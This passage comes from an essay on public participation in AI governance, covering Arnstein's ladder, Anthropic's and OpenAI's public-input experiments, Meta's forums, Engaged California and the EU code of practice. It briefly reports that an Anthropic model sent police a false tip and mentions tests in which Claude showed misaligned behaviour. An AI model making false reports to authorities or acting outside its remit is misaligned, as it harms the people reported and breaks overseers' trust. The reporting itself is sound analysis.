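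By that reasoning, the people affected by a model's general release should have their say mainly through elected legislatures. This works badly for people in countries that can't regulate the developer, since they don't elect the legislature that can. But several of the other cases were closer to *Londoner*. Boxtown is one neighbourhood, and Sama's redundancies affected 1,108 identifiable people. Groups like these can also choose a representative. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan data workers are already organising through the Data Labelers Association. Meta could have asked such a body how workers should flag videos recorded without consent, without disclosing how it trains its models.

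Urgency was not a good excuse in these cases either. Anthropic collected pirated books for more than a year. xAI hurried in Memphis to catch up with its competitors, not to protect anyone. When a decision can't wait, a company can act first and then promptly tell people what it did, why, and how to object. Emergency powers in public law often work this way.

A developer can't write to everyone whose words are in a training set, and people ignore notices if they get too many. But it could publish a list of sources that authors can search, and require customers to tell applicants when a model has helped to judge them. People need notice to use their other rights, because they can't ask for a hearing or claim damages over a decision they have never heard of.

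Compensation requires the least from affected people, since an author can accept $3,000 without knowing how a model learns. It also gives a developer a financial reason to be careful, if the payments exceed what the company saves by being careless. But it works best for losses that money can repair, such as those of the tax service's customers, who could get back everything they lost. A payment can't restore the privacy of the people in the glasses videos, who needed to know before they were recorded that a stranger might watch.

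## Attempts to give the public a say

Some AI developers have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and governments have asked them what rules developers should follow. The value of these consultations depends largely on what the organisers must do with the answers. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, made this point in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods required local officials to involve residents, and Arnstein had seen that officials could do so while giving residents little influence.

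Arnstein ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power people get. More simply, organisers can inform people, as with a system card; consult them, as with a survey; share the decision with them; or hand them control of it. Organisers share a decision only if they need the participants' agreement to go ahead. Arnstein called informing and consulting "tokenism" when nothing more follows, because people can speak but can't make anyone act. She also applied the term to committees on which a few hand-picked residents had seats but could always be outvoted.

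A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder isn't always better. A survey may be enough to decide how chatty a chatbot should be, and few people would want to vote on every model. Arnstein also conceded that the ladder treats officials and residents as two uniform blocs, though neither is. In practice, it helps to ask whether participants could set the agenda or block anything, and whether the organisers had to answer them.

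### Anthropic's collective constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles. In the original method, the model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let the public write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

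A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

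They then looked for statements that people with different views could accept. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.45 and fail, even if the first group were twice as large and overall support were 77%. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. If more than about 28% of either group did not agree with a statement, it would fail even if everyone in the other group agreed.

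*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring gives a minority extra protection only if its members vote differently enough to form their own group. People with a rare illness who are spread across both groups would get none.

The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's standard one. The public put more weight on impartiality and on answers that people with disabilities can use.

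The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Its scores for general knowledge and school mathematics were within half a percentage point of the other model's. Raters found the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The public model's answers also matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three points across the spectrum, probably because people had asked for impartiality and the model declined more often to give an opinion.

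None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

The researchers' judgement of what was irrelevant is also out of date. They removed a participant's statement, "The AI should report illegal activity", because a chatbot couldn't report anything. By 2026 one of Anthropic's models had sent the police a false tip, so the question of whether an AI should report illegal activity now needs an answer.

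The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution. The credits in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) list Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors and thank external reviewers, but don't mention a public panel.

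### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, but the exercise OpenAI ran in 2025 was much more modest.

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained each ranking. They didn't review the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and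 conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. That training could have brought the model's rankings closer to people's, regardless of what the Model Spec required.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, an AI model drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

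OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside. It was least willing to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which override instructions from customers and users. Having a review was reasonable, because someone ranking single answers can't easily see that a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a huge scale. But nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

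In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which includes about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary under one criterion and give the Islamic context under another.

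To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, so they describe the group's preferences better than those of individual members. Models in the GPT-5 family generally met about two of the four main criteria for each prompt.

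Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't always better and that the shortened list of criteria favours dominant views. Even so, anyone can now see what the crowd wanted and where a model departs from it, though OpenAI has no obligation to change its models in response.

### Meta's community forums

Meta has run the longest series of consultations. It started in 2022, when 257 people in five countries discussed climate misinformation. That year it also held a forum on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. It then held forums on generative AI in 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and in 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

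Meta says it chooses the topic, which must be significant, difficult and broader than a single product. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss them in online groups of eight to ten with an automated moderator, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Stanford publishes the results. The main advantage over an ordinary poll is that the second survey records what people think after hearing the arguments.

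The effects on Meta's products are harder to establish. Broxmeyer (2024) announced the results of the 2023 forum in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Two years later, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with influencing notices to users, the choice of a neutral default style and the company's approach to chatbot memory. Participants had overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations if users knew about it. But Meta had commercial reasons to want memory anyway, and it published no measurement of how its chatbots behaved before and after the forum. Meta's clearest claim is that its forum on bullying played "a direct role" in the addition of a tool that detects speech in public virtual spaces.

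In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents with 503 participants in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists these findings but no resulting changes. Stanford planned a second industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

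Meta says another forum that month asked 550 Americans and Indians about wearable devices, including how expectations of privacy would change and who should set the rules. Three months later, the workers in Nairobi described the videos they had labelled from Meta's glasses. The forum couldn't have included these workers, who knew more about the subject than almost anyone, because it drew participants only from the United States and India.

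### Clergy and Californians

Anthropic has consulted people by invitation in 2026. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about how good character forms. The company hopes the talks "might inform" its constitution and the behaviours it tests.

One session has already led to an experiment. Scholars had described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic staff gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests, though Anthropic gave no figures and doesn't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. The scholars supplied an idea that a survey would probably have missed, but Anthropic chose whom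 to invite and decided what to do with the idea.

By contrast, California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most popular themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. These subjects are much broader than the ones companies ask about. But volunteers may care more about AI than other residents do, and the state promises only that the results will help guide policy.

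### Why companies seldom ask

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts for *Going Public*, an early study of participation in companies that develop AI. The interviewees mostly favoured involving the public, but the work was expensive and scattered across teams that didn't coordinate. Some feared exploiting participants. Companies had little incentive to be open about such work, and staff building a general-purpose model couldn't easily say whom it would affect. The resulting projects gave participants no power over decisions.

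Research since then shows that the public takes part more often but has little more power. Deng and colleagues found that after 2023 companies more often involved users in testing products and looking for faults. Most of this happened after the main features were fixed, and user researchers usually relayed what users said. Teams with questions about fairness had to rely on customer-support channels designed for other purposes. Managers were reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders. Limits on collecting demographic data, meant to protect people, made it harder to recruit from marginalised groups.

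The outsiders companies most often involved were users, specialists such as doctors, and data annotators, not people who are affected by a product without using it. Staff also can't assume that the public shares their priorities. One survey in the review found that practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy.

### Drafting the EU code

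Public bodies consult under more formal rules, but some participants can still get closer to the drafters than others. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up the code of practice for general-purpose AI, whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

The Commission received about 430 responses to a first consultation in 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants, from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere, joined the opening meeting that September. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, which is very little time for a small charity without lawyers.

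Developers of general-purpose models also got their own workshops with the experts leading the groups. The Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the workshops gave large technology companies a structural advantage over everyone else. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at how little the draft did to protect reliable information.

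The third draft made it optional for developers to assess several risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. A group of members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the Act, called this kind of narrowing "dangerous, undemocratic". The final text of July 2025 partly reversed the change. It requires developers to consider such risks when they look for systemic ones, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess.

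Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, presented the result differently: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Developers didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The code was voluntary and would be useless if no developers signed it, so the Commission had a practical reason to listen to them. This gave developers bargaining power that campaign groups didn't have.

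### Who could set the agenda, block or demand an answer

| Exercise | Could participants set the agenda? | Could they block anything? | Did the organisers have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's collective constitution | Partly; they wrote statements about chatbot behaviour | Single statements, but no model or release | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | No; OpenAI selected the prompts | No | No, though it published some reasons |
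| Meta's forums | No; the companies set the topics | No | No, though Meta promised updates |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Partly, in conversation | No | No |
| Engaged California | Partly; residents named their own priorities | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Partly, within the limits of the AI Act | Developers could refuse to sign; others had no equivalent | Not individually |

Nearly all of this is consultation by Arnstein's standard. The narrow agendas may matter as much as the lack of a veto. The companies asked people about tone, memory and privacy, but not whether or how fast to build the next model. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

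From 2009, Facebook (now Meta) let its users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million voters, a threshold that users could hardly ever have met. The company went ahead with its proposals.

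A duty to reply, like the one American agencies have when they change a rule, would be easier to make work. Meta has taken a step towards this. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the forums' results, and that Stanford would call past participants to tell them what the company had done. A company could go further and promise, before a forum starts, that by a set date it will either accept each main recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing it.

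### Random panels and organised groups

A representative panel includes people whom no organisation speaks for. It is also hard to lobby in advance, because nobody knows who will be on it. Members have time to learn about a subject, and their careers don't depend on the answer. In the drafting of the EU code, by contrast, the participants with the most staff could attend every meeting and comment on every draft. Citizens' Track on AI, launched with the support of several research and civic groups, is a campaign to give citizens' assemblies a regular place in international AI governance.

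But a panel meets for a few days and then dissolves, so it can't check whether the company follows its recommendations. The organisers usually choose the question and approve the briefing. A random sample will also usually leave out small groups. If 3,000 adults live beside a data centre in a country of about 260 million adults, only about one in ninety panels of 1,000 people would include any of them.

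Organised groups can follow a decision for years, hire experts and go to court. Residents in Memphis had lawyers to check the official count of xAI's turbines, and authors won a settlement from Anthropic. Hollywood's writers went further up Arnstein's ladder by striking, which no panel has the power to do. After nearly five months on strike in 2023, their union won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

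Organised groups represent the public imperfectly because their leaders speak only for their members, and the best-funded groups often represent business. A writers' union has no reason to bargain for people whose photographs are in a training set. People with a common problem may also be too poor, too scattered or too frightened of losing their jobs to organise.

A random panel suits a question that affects nearly everyone in a similar way, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics. Where a decision puts most of the burden on a few people, those people need their own representatives. There is a precedent in drug regulation, where patients sit on some of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees alongside doctors and statisticians. The FDA doesn't have to follow its committees' advice, but a patient on a committee can ask a question that the company must answer in front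 of the regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* proposes applying ideas from public engagement in drug development to AI.
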